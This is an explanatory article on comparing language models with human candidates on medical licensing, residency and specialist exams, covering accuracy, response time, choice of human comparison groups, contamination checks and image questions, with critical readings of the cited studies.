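# Comparing language models with human candidates on medical exams: accuracy, response time and explanations

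## What is compared when a language model sits a medical exam

In most countries, doctors take long multiple-choice exams on their way into practice, often several over a career. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have given the same questions to large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. They compare the models' results with those of human candidates. Nearly every comparison reports the number of correct answers. Some also report how long the model took, and some rate the explanations it wrote. Examiners collect plenty of answers from human candidates, some timings and almost no explanations, so the human evidence for these comparisons is very uneven.

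### Items, keys and distractors

An item is one exam question together with its answer options. The US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2021) gives an example in its guide for question writers. A 32-year-old man has grown steadily weaker in his arms and legs over four days. He had a respiratory infection ten days ago, and the doctor finds no tendon reflexes. The candidate must choose the most likely diagnosis from five options. The correct answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can follow an infection.

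The right option is the key and the other four are distractors. A good distractor is plausible. NBME explains that experts would call all four distractors in the specimen somewhat likely, but less likely than Guillain-Barré. The key is therefore the exam authority's judgement of which option is correct, and authorities sometimes revise it. A cancelled item is one the authority withdraws from normal scoring after the exam, for instance because two options turn out to be equally defensible. Some countries call such items annulled or invalidated.

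Once candidates have sat the exam, the authority can work out each item's human facility, the share of them who answered it correctly. A high value means an easy item. (Many exam bodies call the same figure the "difficulty index", which is unfortunate, since the index goes up as the difficulty goes down.)

### Licensing, residency-entrance and specialist exams

A licensing exam decides who may practise. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three parts, called Steps, and candidates pass or fail each one. No fixed share of candidates has to fail. According to USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts*, candidates typically need to answer about 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, though the exact figure varies by Step and by version of the exam. Since January 2022, candidates who pass Step 1 have seen only the word "Pass" on their report. USMLE made this change to reduce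 the emphasis on secondary uses of the score and keep the exam focused on licensing.

A residency-entrance exam, such as Spain's, allocates training places among people who already have a medical degree. For the January 2027 sitting, Ministerio de Sanidad's *Orden SND/854/2026, de 4 de agosto* (2026) gives candidates four and a half hours for 200 questions plus 10 reserve questions, which replace any that the examiners cancel. A correct answer earns three points, a wrong one loses one, and a blank scores zero. The health ministry then rescales the marks so that the average of the best tenth of papers equals 90 points, adds roughly ten more for a strong university record, and ranks the candidates. The top candidate chooses first among 9,676 places in medicine. The minimum score is anything above zero.

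Doctors take specialist exams after training in a field. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies physicians as ready for independent practice based partly on an exam with up to 240 questions. ABIM's *Register, Prepare For and Take Your Internal Medicine Certification Exam* explains that the pass mark is an absolute standard, which does not depend on how other candidates perform.

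A model that answers 75% of items correctly would comfortably pass a typical American licensing exam. Spain ranks candidates by score, so the model's position there would depend on how the other candidates did.

The exam also determines who can serve as the human comparison group, such as second-year students, graduates competing for a post or trained specialists. Some studies have no such group. *Performance of large language models* (Kafagi, Atassi and Kafagi, 2026) tested four models on 240 questions in the style of the British specialist exam in urology and compared their scores only with an indicative pass mark of 74%.

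### From question to recorded answer

The simplest way to examine a model is to paste each item into a chat window and copy the reply. Researchers now more often write software that sends the items to the model and saves the replies. The text sent, called the prompt, contains the item and usually an instruction. Kafagi and colleagues, for example, told their models to return only the letter of the best option.

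Researchers have to identify which option the model chose before they can mark its answer. This is easy when the reply is just "B", but models sometimes add brackets, a sentence or a paragraph. In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) used a program that took the first letter from A to E in the reply. Researchers then compare the extracted option with the answer key, as a marking machine does with a candidate's sheet.

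A run is one complete pass of a model through the questions. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run can give different answers. In the urology study, the overall scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a modest standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points across five runs, but the standard deviation for questions about female urology was 22.8 points.

Researchers who test several models, or one model under several settings, can also calculate each item's model facility, the share of those models or settings that answer it correctly. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve combinations of model and setting on Spain's entrance exams for medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. All twelve were right on the same 668 of 828 items, so model facility was 100% for about four items in five.

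Many current models are reasoning models, which generate working before they give a final answer. This working is often much longer than the answer itself. Models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and those in the working are called reasoning tokens. Developers often let users set how much working the model does. García-Hidalgo and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high effort, each with two different prompts, so it made up six of the twelve entries in their panel. Telling a reasoning model to reply with a single letter shortens the visible reply, but the model may still generate hundreds of reasoning tokens first.

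Every model also has a training cut-off, the date after which no text went into its main training data. If that data includes exam questions or their answers, which is called contamination, the model may have the same advantage as a student who saw the paper beforehand. Contamination is less likely when the exam was held after the cut-off, although new papers can reuse old material. Cut-off dates are not always public. Of the thirteen models that Cirkel and colleagues tested, six had published cut-offs, between June 2024 and August 2025. The developers of the other seven had disclosed no verifiable date.

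### What examiners record about people

Accuracy is the share of items on which the chosen option matches the key. Data on human accuracy exist because exams record candidates' answers. Spain's Ministerio de Sanidad publishes the number of right, wrong and blank answers for every named candidate, though not every authority releases this much.

A model's speed is usually given as latency, the time between sending a question and receiving the answer. Spanish candidates answer on paper, and the published results contain no times. The rules allow four and a half hours for 210 questions, or about 77 seconds each. This is the maximum average time per question and doesn't show how long candidates actually needed.

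Computer-based exams can record how long candidates spend on each question. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 NBME competition in which teams tried to predict the average number of seconds candidates would need for each question. Checking those predictions requires real response times.

Explanations are the hardest to compare. A rationale is the written explanation given for a chosen answer. It is coherent if it is consistent with itself and supports the chosen option, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. A rationale can be coherent without being faithful. For example, a model may choose an option because of a quirk in the wording and then justify it with sensible physiology. People do this too, but exam candidates who only mark an option leave no rationale, so anyone who wants human explanations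 for comparison has to recruit people and ask for them.

A paper can report that a model beat human candidates on accuracy, speed and explanations even if only the accuracy comparison uses the candidates' actual results. The speed comparison may use the exam's time limit instead of the time candidates took, and the model's explanations may be judged without any from candidates to compare them with.

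### From ChatGPT in 2023 to the scores of 2026

The report that made the subject famous appeared in February 2023. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, gave ChatGPT sample questions from all three Steps and concluded that it performed "at or near the passing threshold". Earlier language models had managed between 37% and 50% on questions of this type, so this was a real jump. The phrase was a little generous, though. With the questions in their original wording, ChatGPT scored 55.8%, 59.1% and 61.3% on the three Steps if one left out the replies that the physicians marking them found indeterminate. With those replies included, Step 1 fell to 36.1%. (The physicians also rated ChatGPT's explanations, which was unusual at the time.)

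*ChatGPT in medical school* (Friederichs, Friederichs and März, 2023) followed in June with an early comparison with actual students. It used the progress test of German-speaking medical schools, a 200-question exam set at the level expected of graduates. Students in every year sit it twice a year so that their schools can track their progress. The researchers pasted 400 questions into ChatGPT's web page in German and could evaluate 395 of the replies. ChatGPT got 65.5% of them right. First-year students averaged 18.0%, third-years 37.1%, fifth-years 52.7% and sixth-years 60.7%.

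Friederichs and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT outperformed almost all students in years one to three and was comparable with those in the second half of the course. Their statistical test can also be used to estimate the share of students ChatGPT outscored, because it in effect measures how far ChatGPT was above each year's average, in units of that year's spread. Assuming a roughly bell-shaped distribution, ChatGPT was ahead of about 86% of fourth-years and 60% of sixth-years. However, the exam does not count towards a grade, students typically do not prepare for it, and it offers a "don't know" option to discourage guessing, so candidates in a licensing exam would have been harder to outscore.

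The same study measured ChatGPT's response time as the interval between one press of the Enter key and the next, minus ten seconds for copying and pasting. The researchers worked in the mornings to avoid the hours when American users slowed the service down. ChatGPT took an average of 22.8 seconds per answer, and slower answers were no more or less likely to be right. It did somewhat better on questions that students found easy, but the correlation was weak (0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

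The figures for GPT-3.5 are historical, because developers surpassed that model within weeks. *Performance stability despite iteration* cites a study by Bicknell and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 scored 60.0% on USMLE questions, its successor GPT-4 scored 81.1% and the later GPT-4o scored 90.4%, while medical students averaged 59.3%. In Spain, García-Hidalgo and colleagues report a similar rise, from about 51% for GPT-3.5 on the medical entrance exam to a best result of 94.8% across the four exams of January 2026.

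Comparing models by their scores on different exams is risky because the exams differ in difficulty. Cirkel and colleagues avoided this by giving successive OpenAI models the same set of recent German questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 66.16% and GPT-5.4 scored 98.30%. When all questions were counted, including those with images, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 99.31% on twelve sittings of the exam that German students take after their second year.

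Language models took slightly longer to do well on specialist exams. The four models in the urology study scored between 70.4% and 82.4%, compared with an earlier 35% for ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination*, five models scored between 79.2% and 93.3% on two sittings of the anaesthesiology exam. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination*, ChatGPT-5 scored 79.2% on a Polish cardiology exam, while the 153 physicians who sat it averaged 72.5%. With only 120 questions, that difference was not statistically significant.

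### Who uses the comparisons

Teachers and students mostly want to know whether a model is safe to revise with. Clinicians and trainees already use models to prepare for licensing exams, as *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?* notes. The total score doesn't help them much. A urology trainee, for example, needs to know that none of the four models in the urology study scored above 54.7% on children's urology, even those that passed overall.

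Exam bodies normally try out a new item on live candidates before it can count, which is slow and risks leaking the question. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) tested whether models could estimate the item's difficulty instead. Two of the three work for the body that certifies American physician assistants. The study used thirteen models to answer items as simulated candidates and six models to judge which of two items was harder. The judgements predicted difficulty more consistently, and adding the simulated candidates' answers improved the predictions only slightly. The best combined predictions had a correlation of 0.447 with the real difficulty of USMLE items, well above the 0.25 of the best entry in the 2024 competition but still far from good enough to replace human candidates.

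Developers use medical exams as benchmarks, fixed sets of questions for comparing models. This worked well when scores ranged from 40% to 80%. When several models score above 98%, a difference between two of them may be due to a handful of questions and some luck.

The most prominent use of exam scores is in arguments about whether models are clinically competent. Kung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that their results might bear on clinical decision-making. Such arguments depend on construct validity, the degree to which a test score measures the ability it is taken to measure. Examiners have evidence that their exams help select human doctors, but García-Hidalgo and colleagues point out that this evidence does not automatically carry over to a model, which may have encountered exam material before and may reach its answers differently.

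Answering exam questions also differs from handling patients. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* points out that doctors face a sequence of linked decisions, from the first symptoms through tests to treatment and follow-up, so a score per question can overstate performance on whole cases. For example, if a model is right 95% of the time on each of five steps, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole case right about 77% of the time.

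## Choosing the human comparison group

Researchers can take human results from an exam authority's records or recruit people to answer the questions. Recruits may be volunteers at any stage of training or specialists in the field, and they may answer alone or agree on answers as a panel. The same model can compare well with one of these groups and poorly with another. For this reason, Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, advises researchers to specify which human population they are using as a reference. People and models should also answer the same items under similar conditions, and researchers should justify any difference.

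### Official records of real candidates

The largest human groups come from exam bodies. Uriel Katz, Eran Cohen and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 849 physicians who sat Israel's 2022 specialist board exams in internal medicine, general surgery, paediatrics, psychiatry, and obstetrics and gynaecology. The Israeli Medical Association supplied the physicians' scores. Cohen said most countries would not do this, in Ynetnews' *Israeli study shows ChatGPT scores better than doctors in license exams*. Each model took each exam 120 times so the researchers could see how much its rank varied between runs.

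In *NEJM Medical Board Residency Exams Question Answering Benchmark* (Katz and Cohen, 2023), GPT-4's median run scored higher than about 75% of the physicians in psychiatry but only about 17% in paediatrics. It ranked near the middle in internal medicine and surgery. Its median score cleared the 65% pass mark in four of the five specialties.

These physicians had a strong incentive to do well, and Cohen told Ynetnews that residents study intensely for the exam over a long period. Still, about a quarter of them failed in various specialties, and their scores ranged from 30 to 85. A researcher who recruited five residents could easily have picked five from the same end of that range. No researcher could recruit hundreds of volunteers and get them to study this hard.

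Official records usually lack detail. An exam body may release only each candidate's total score, without answers to individual questions, response times or explanations. This matters when the model skips part of the exam. *LLMs’ Comparable Performance to Physicians on Medical Board Examination* explains that the Israeli comparison left out questions that needed image analysis and used an English translation of the Hebrew originals. If only candidates' totals are available and they include image questions, researchers can't remove those questions to match the model's score.

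Item-level records let researchers compare students and models on the same questions. The German exam institute gave Cirkel and colleagues the share of students who answered each item correctly, based on 119,878 sittings, so they could calculate the students' average on the questions each model had seen. On the exam after the second year, students averaged 71.21% on text-only items and 64.27% on items with images. Their average on the whole exam works out at about 70.2%, so comparing it with a model's text-only score would have overstated the model's performance relative to the students by one point. The difference is small because only about one item in seven had an image.

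Some researchers get item-level data from candidates themselves. *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty* (Benito, Isla-Jover and colleagues, 2026) used answers that candidates had submitted to a private exam academy's website to get an early estimate of their rank. There were 5,066 answer sheets from an exam that 13,711 people sat, but the candidates chose whether to submit them. People who suspected they had done badly may have been less likely to submit their answers, or more likely because they were anxious to find out their rank. The Spanish health ministry publishes every candidate's totals, so researchers could check whether the people who submitted their answers resemble everyone else.

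### "Expert level" depends on the expert

Exam records describe people who are trying to qualify, so researchers who want to compare a model with qualified doctors normally have to recruit some. Thirunavukarasu, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large language models approach expert-level clinical knowledge and reasoning in ophthalmology*, using a mock version of the written exam that British eye doctors must pass to become specialists. Ten doctors answered the same 87 questions as the models, independently and without books or the internet.

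| Who answered | Correct answers out of 87 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists | 56, 60, 66, 72, 78 | 64, 69, 76, 83, 90 |
| Three eye-doctor trainees | 57, 59, 63 | 66, 68, 72 |
| Two junior doctors outside the specialty | 36, 38 | 41, 44 |
| GPT-4 | 60 | 69 |

GPT-4 beat one specialist, tied with another and lost to three. All five specialists had passed the real exam, yet the lowest scorer did worse than every trainee. That specialist's score was also slightly below the 66.06% average for real candidates on the official papers between 2017 and 2022, and just above the average pass mark of 63.75%. This comparison is rough because those papers contained different questions. If the study had recruited only this specialist, readers could have concluded that GPT-4 outperformed experts. If it had recruited only the top scorer, GPT-4's 69% would have been 21 points short.

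The abstract mistakenly gives the trainees' scores as 57–63%. These are raw marks out of 87, and the correct percentages are 66–72%. Anyone who read only the abstract would conclude that GPT-4 beat all three trainees, when one of them scored higher than GPT-4.

Before starting, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues calculated that 63 questions would be enough to detect a ten-point advantage for a model, but the calculation did not account for the number of doctors. Adding questions would make the five specialists' scores more precise, but a better estimate of how specialists in general would score requires more specialists. The five averaged 76%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If they had been a random sample of eye specialists, which they were not, the 95% confidence interval for the average specialist's score would be roughly 64% to 89%. That interval is wide enough to include GPT-4's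 69% and almost any other good score.

Small comparison groups are still common. *Performance of Large Language Models and Top-Decile Doctors on an Undergraduate Ophthalmology* compared four models, which scored 80% to 91%, with three high-achieving doctors, who scored 74% to 78%. Three people can easily get similar scores by chance, so the doctors' narrow range doesn't make the human figure precise. Because the doctors were also selected for past success, the result supports a conclusion only about those three.

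### A panel is not a person

Doctors who pool their answers usually outscore each of them alone. If three doctors are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. Real doctors share some misconceptions, so the gain is normally smaller, but comparing a model with a panel is still not equivalent to comparing it with a single doctor.

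*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) tested five physicians on a sample of 90 questions from its benchmark, MedEvalArena, a 300-question exam that six language models wrote and vetted. A single physician answered each of 30 questions, and 22 of these answers were right (73%). Two physicians answered each of the other 60, and when one was right and the other wrong, a third who had not seen the question broke the tie. With ties broken this way, the physicians got 55 of the 60 right (92%).

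The 18-point gap does not cleanly measure what a second and third opinion add, because the 30 questions and the 60 questions were different. The published counts allow a better estimate. The two physicians agreed on 41 of the 60 questions and split on 19. If a split means that one was right and one wrong, both must have been right on between 36 and 41 questions for the final total to reach 55. Their average individual accuracy on these questions was therefore between 76% and 84%, and the tie-breaks added between 7.5 and 16 points.

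The headline figure for physicians, 85.6%, combines the two kinds of question, so it is neither the score of a typical physician nor the score of a panel. Prem and colleagues counted the models as correct on a question when at least three of the six answered it correctly, which gave 94.4%. The difference of 8.9 points was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to detect a difference of less than 14 or 15 points. They describe the physicians as a reference for the difficulty of the questions and do not treat the result as proof that models and physicians are equal. Their confidence interval for the physicians, 79.4% to 91.7%, accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of physicians, so a different five physicians might have scored outside it.

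The physicians' specialties also matter. Three internists, two general surgeons and a neurologist took part, though one of the six only reviewed questions that the others had flagged. The exam covered 31 specialties, and a surgeon's wrong answer to a psychiatry question is little evidence of how much psychiatrists know. The six models tested had also voted on which questions to keep, which probably gave them a slight advantage.

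The Spanish study had a much stronger panel. Teachers at the exam academy, at least two for each specialty, met after the exam and agreed on an answer to every question within the candidates' time limit. Benito and colleagues compared them with the models on 176 text questions:

| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Teachers' panel | 94.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.8% |
| Average candidate who submitted answers | 56.6% |

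o1 scored 36 points above one human group and slightly below the other, so the choice of group determines whether the model appears better or worse than humans. Candidates can't consult a specialist on each subject, such as a cardiologist for the heart questions, as the panel in effect did. The teachers could also use textbooks, scientific papers and language models, though they reportedly did so very little, and only for ambiguous questions. Still, if a human panel consults a model, the researchers are partly comparing one model with another.

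A panel like this is useful instead for checking the official answer key. If two cardiologists disagree with the key on a heart question, someone should review the question.

### Preparation, stakes, time and books

Two groups with the same qualifications can score differently because they sat the questions under different conditions. Most obviously, exam candidates revise and working doctors mostly do not, so a specialist asked to join a study at short notice is at a disadvantage that has little to do with skill.

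The size of this disadvantage is unclear. In *Spontaneously retrievable knowledge of German general practitioners depending on time since graduation*, 161 family doctors sat a progress test and averaged 50 correct answers, ranging from 33 to 60. Those who had graduated longer ago scored lower, but the correlation was weak (−0.17), so time since graduation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores.

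*Difference in the general medicine in-training examination score between community-based hospitals* reports that longer study time correlated with higher scores among 15,188 Japanese residents, though keen residents may both study more and know more to begin with. First-year residents at community hospitals also scored 2.5 points higher than those at university hospitals. That difference is small, but it could affect comparison groups because researchers tend to recruit from the hospital they work in, which is often a university hospital.

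People try harder when more is at stake. A licensing exam affects a candidate's career, while a volunteer who gets bored can guess the remaining answers without losing anything. Paying volunteers helps to recruit them but does not necessarily make them try harder. Prem and colleagues paid their physicians the market rate for their time, regardless of performance. A bonus for correct answers would give volunteers more reason to concentrate, but it would also give unsupervised ones a reason to look things up.

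Differences in marking rules can also distort the comparison. In the Spanish exam, a correct answer earns three points and a wrong one loses one, so a blind guess among four options gains nothing on average. A cautious candidate may therefore leave the question blank, while volunteers who face no penalty will guess and get about a quarter of those guesses right. If researchers compare the percentages of correct answers, the volunteers will appear to know more than equally knowledgeable candidates.

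Researchers should choose the time limit and the reference works they allow to suit the question they want to answer. To compare a model with exam candidates, they should give recruits the exam's time limit and no books. To compare it with doctors at work, it makes more sense to allow the reference works those doctors use, and to report that they did. Mixed conditions, such as unlimited time without books, cause problems because they match neither an exam nor a clinic.

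The clearest measurement of how much testing conditions affect human scores comes from outside medicine. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 153 people a set of 960 everyday images, each with a question. In the hardest condition, people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Accuracy among the online participants rose from 66.9% in the hardest condition to 81.0% in the easiest, and the largest difference on a single set of questions was 24 points. Of 20 models, 13 beat people in the hardest condition and 6 beat people in the easiest, so the comparison reversed for seven models even though their answers had not changed. The size of the effect will not carry over to medical exams, which do not limit viewing to 80 milliseconds.

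### What studies disclose about their human groups

Readers can allow for such differences only if researchers report them. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines, the human results with which researchers compared AI models. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably, even though claims of "super-human" performance often rest on them. Their checklist of recommendations covers the design, execution and reporting of a baseline.

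Kang and colleagues found much the same in a narrower field. They audited 101 reports that introduced tests of how well models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human result and 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, so only about a fifth gave both. One report stated a time limit for the people who took part, and one gave the screen resolution. As Kang and colleagues point out, these are gaps in documentation and the original experiments may have been careful, but nobody can now tell whether they were. On one test, the published human accuracy was 98.95%, while Kang and colleagues' own participants scored 60.6% under the best conditions, with a sample of the same questions and only two options to choose from. These participants could not zoom in on small details, which may explain part of the difference.

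Describing the human group is easier when a medical exam study uses real candidates, because the exam authority has already fixed and published most of their testing conditions. If researchers recruit doctors instead, they have to supply these details themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, contains a short list that transfers well to exams. Researchers should report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also report the human scores, the testing conditions, the resources participants could use, and every difference between the human test and the model's test. If there is no human group, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of reference.

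For exams, reporting each person's score as well as the group average is useful. The ophthalmology study is particularly informative about the limits of "expert level" because its tables list all ten doctors separately. They show that one specialist scored 64%, which readers could not have learned from the specialists' average of 76%.

### A procedure for choosing and describing the group

The choice should start from the sentence the researchers hope to write in their conclusion, because each group supports a different one.

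| Human group | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Official records of all candidates | The model scored higher than a given share of the people who sat this exam | The model is better than practising specialists |
| Results that candidates submitted themselves | The model scored higher than the average candidate who submitted results | The same claim about all candidates, unless the two groups match |
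| Recruited students or doctors | The model scored higher than these people under these conditions | A claim about their whole profession, if the group is small or unrepresentative |
| Specialists who answer alone | The model scored within, above or below the range of these specialists | The model has reached "expert level" in general |
| A panel that agrees on answers | The model matched the key about as often as a group of experts working together | The model is as good as, or better than, a single doctor |
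| No human group, only a pass mark | The model would have passed | Any claim about how it compares with people |

With the claim settled, the rest can go in this order:

1. Ask the exam authority for the share of candidates who answered each item correctly. If it releases only totals, compare them with the model's score on the whole exam, or state which questions the model skipped.
2. If recruitment is necessary, define the population first ("eye specialists who passed the exam within the last ten years", for example) and look for people in more than one hospital.
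3. Decide how many people to recruit as well as how many questions to ask. If specialists vary as much as the five in the ophthalmology study, it takes about 19 of them to estimate their average to within five points either way.
4. Fix the time limit, the permitted reference works, the marking rules and the payment before anyone starts. Ask participants how much they have revised and when they last sat a similar exam. Rule out the use of language models, and supervise the session if possible.
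5. Have every participant answer alone before any discussion. A panel can always combine individual answers later, but nobody can recover individual answers from a consensus.
6. Publish the number of participants, their specialties and experience, how they were recruited, the conditions and every individual score. Report the panel's score separately, along with the rule for settling disagreements.

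## Giving the model the questions under fair conditions

Exam candidates all get the same paper in the same language, under the exam authority's rules. When a model is tested, the researchers decide whether to include the images, how to present linked questions, what instructions to add and whether to allow web search. Several of these choices can change a score by many points.

The German study by Cirkel and colleagues is a good example because the exam authority cooperated and the researchers documented most of what they did. In February and March 2026 they gave the models 7,485 items from 24 exams, for which they also had the results of 119,878 student sittings. Half of the exams were for students who had finished their second year, and half were for students who had finished their fifth.

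### Has the model seen the questions?

Questions from public sets are the most likely to have appeared in a model's training text. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma 1.6, an open collection of training text, for the test questions of MedQA, a popular set of American licensing questions. They found matching strings of eight tokens for 99.21% of the questions, or all but about ten, and for 34.13% of those in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams.

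The 99% counts matches of eight tokens, which don't prove that the collection contains the whole question, let alone the answer, because exam questions are full of stock phrases about patients who come to the emergency department. Gallifant and colleagues also used Dolma only as a stand-in for the internet, since the developers of all but one of the models they tested had not trained on it specifically. The exception was trained only on Dolma and scored 31.22% on MedQA questions, not far above guessing. A question can therefore be in the training data without the model having learned to answer it. Still, nobody who tests a model on MedQA can assume that the questions are new to it.

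Programs that collect web pages for training are less likely to pick up the German items, because exam-preparation companies license them and keep them behind a paid login. Some items have probably still leaked into study materials that students share, so Cirkel and colleagues checked the scores for two patterns that contamination should produce.

The cut-off test compares a model's accuracy on exams from just before and just after its training cut-off. If memorised questions were raising its score, it should do worse on the later exams. Three of the models had published cut-offs that fell between the spring exams (March and April 2024) and the autumn exams (October 2024). All three are open models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers subtracted each model's spring accuracy on text items from its autumn accuracy.

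| Model and cut-off | Change in points, exam after year 2 (95% interval) | Change in points, exam after year 5 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B, June 2024 | −0.22 (−4.32 to +3.79) | −1.03 (−6.14 to +4.04) |
| gpt-oss 120B, June 2024 | −0.14 (−3.57 to +3.21) | −3.35 (−7.24 to +0.14) |
| Gemma 3, August 2024 | −0.86 (−7.84 to +6.08) | −2.80 (−9.66 to +4.01) |

Cirkel and colleagues write that all six intervals "comfortably include zero", but one ends at +0.14 and only barely includes it. Their better argument concerns models with later cut-offs. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could have been trained on both the spring and the autumn papers, and they also did worse on the autumn exam after year five, by 3.76, 2.62 and 2.26 points, so the autumn paper was apparently just harder. Subtracting the average fall of those three models reduces the drop for gpt-oss 120B from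 3.35 points to about half a point.

However, the intervals are too wide to exclude modest contamination. If gpt-oss 20B, which answered about 90% of the text items in this exam correctly, had memorised a fifth of the spring paper, its score would have risen by only about two percentage points, because it would have got most of those questions right anyway. The test could easily miss a difference that small. The spring exams were also only two or three months old at the June cut-off, so their questions had little time to spread.

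The trend test uses all thirteen models. Older questions have had longer to spread online, so contamination should make models more accurate on older exams. For each model, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between date and accuracy across the twelve sittings of each exam. A negative correlation means the model did better on older sittings. The correlations ran from −0.586 to +0.357 on the exam after year two and from −0.336 to +0.322 on the exam after year five, with no pattern by type of model or cut-off.

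With twelve sittings, a correlation has to reach about 0.59 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The −0.586 for GPT-5.4 falls just short, and one value of that size among 26 is unsurprising. GPT-5.4's accuracy on those papers also varied only from 98.9% to 100%, a range of about three questions per sitting.

Neither test would reliably detect a model that had learned from reworded versions of the questions on study websites. Ruling that out would require searching the training data, which most developers do not disclose. The results are good evidence against large-scale memorisation of the German papers, but weak evidence against subtler forms of exposure to the questions.

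### Other ways to look for contamination

Some researchers test for memorised questions more directly. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed twelve models only the answer options of public exam questions and told them to reconstruct each question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of them. On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest.

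The 7.4 points probably arise because easy questions are easier both to reconstruct and to answer, rather than because the models remember them. Two independent runs of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed 120 successful reconstructions. Both runs judged that a reader could infer 107 of them from the options and textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail from the original in any of them. Nananukul and Kejriwal also gave the models the first half of each of 180 questions, named the source and asked for the exact second half. Only 10 of 2,160 attempts came close to the original wording. When they compared models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were no more likely to answer it correctly.

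Contamination seems to help some models. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* estimates that about 25% of its public questions were contaminated for MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, and 12% for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. It also reports that both models were notably less accurate on 200 uncontaminated questions.

Another way to check for contamination is a quiz in which the model must pick the original question from among paraphrases. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) used this quiz on exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026. It estimated contamination for Llama-3.3-70B at 17.5% to 18% for the 2015 exams and 13.5% to 18% for the 2026 exams. Meta released that model before 2026, so the true figure for the 2026 exams should be close to zero. The quiz may therefore partly measure how well a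 model can tell natural exam wording from a paraphrase.

The simplest protection against memorisation is an exam held after the model's release. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on Spanish residency exams. The latest exam, from January 2026, took place after all four models were released. They scored between 1.2 and 4.9 points higher on it than on the older exams, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. The researchers acknowledge that the new exam may have been easier. Comparing candidates' scores on the old and new exams would help to check this.

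*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) took a similar approach, using 998 dermatology questions written from case reports that became public after every tested model's cut-off. To confirm the dates, the researchers searched for earlier versions of the reports, including preprints, and discarded 96 of 1,372 reports.

### Supplying the images

Only eight of the thirteen models in the German study could process images. Cirkel and colleagues therefore defined a text-only subset of 6,471 items that every model answered, because comparing one model's score on the whole exam with another's on the text questions would have been unfair. They gave the 952 items with images to those eight models alone, as original files without captions or transcribed text.

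Benito and colleagues handled the same problem in Spain by dropping all 25 image questions, because one of their two models accepted only text. This makes the models comparable with each other but leaves out the part of the exam where models are weakest relative to people. The German results show how much leaving out image questions can affect the comparison with human candidates.

| Who answered | Year 2 exam: text | Year 2 exam: images | Year 5 exam: text | Year 5 exam: images |
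|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 71.21% | 64.27% | 74.66% | 70.74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.63% | 97.31% | 98.86% | 94.44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.50% | 92.12% | 98.03% | 92.59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.26% | 82.50% | 98.15% | 90.74% |
| Qwen3-VL | 98.42% | 69.81% | 94.73% | 81.71% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.45% | 46.15% | 93.16% | 77.78% |

On text items in the year 2 exam, the five models scored within about five points of one another. On image items, the best and worst were 51 points apart, and Mistral Large 3 scored well below the average student.

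Students also found the image items harder, so vision doesn't explain all of the drop. To allow for this, Cirkel and colleagues calculated an error-rate ratio, which is the share of image items answered wrongly divided by the share of text items answered wrongly. In the year 2 exam, students got 35.73% of image items and 28.79% of text items wrong, a ratio of 1.24. Claude Opus 4.6 got 17.50% of image items and 0.74% of text items wrong, a ratio of 23.5. In both exams, the ratio was far higher for every model than for students.

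The ratio cannot be used to rank models, because it depends heavily on how many text items a model gets wrong. Mistral Large 3 missed more than half of the image items, yet its ratio was only 9.7, less than half that of Opus. If Opus had missed another 24 of the 3,227 text items, its ratio would have halved even with the same image results. Cirkel and colleagues at one point describe the ratio as unaffected by baseline accuracy, but later correctly warn that it is sensitive to baseline accuracy.

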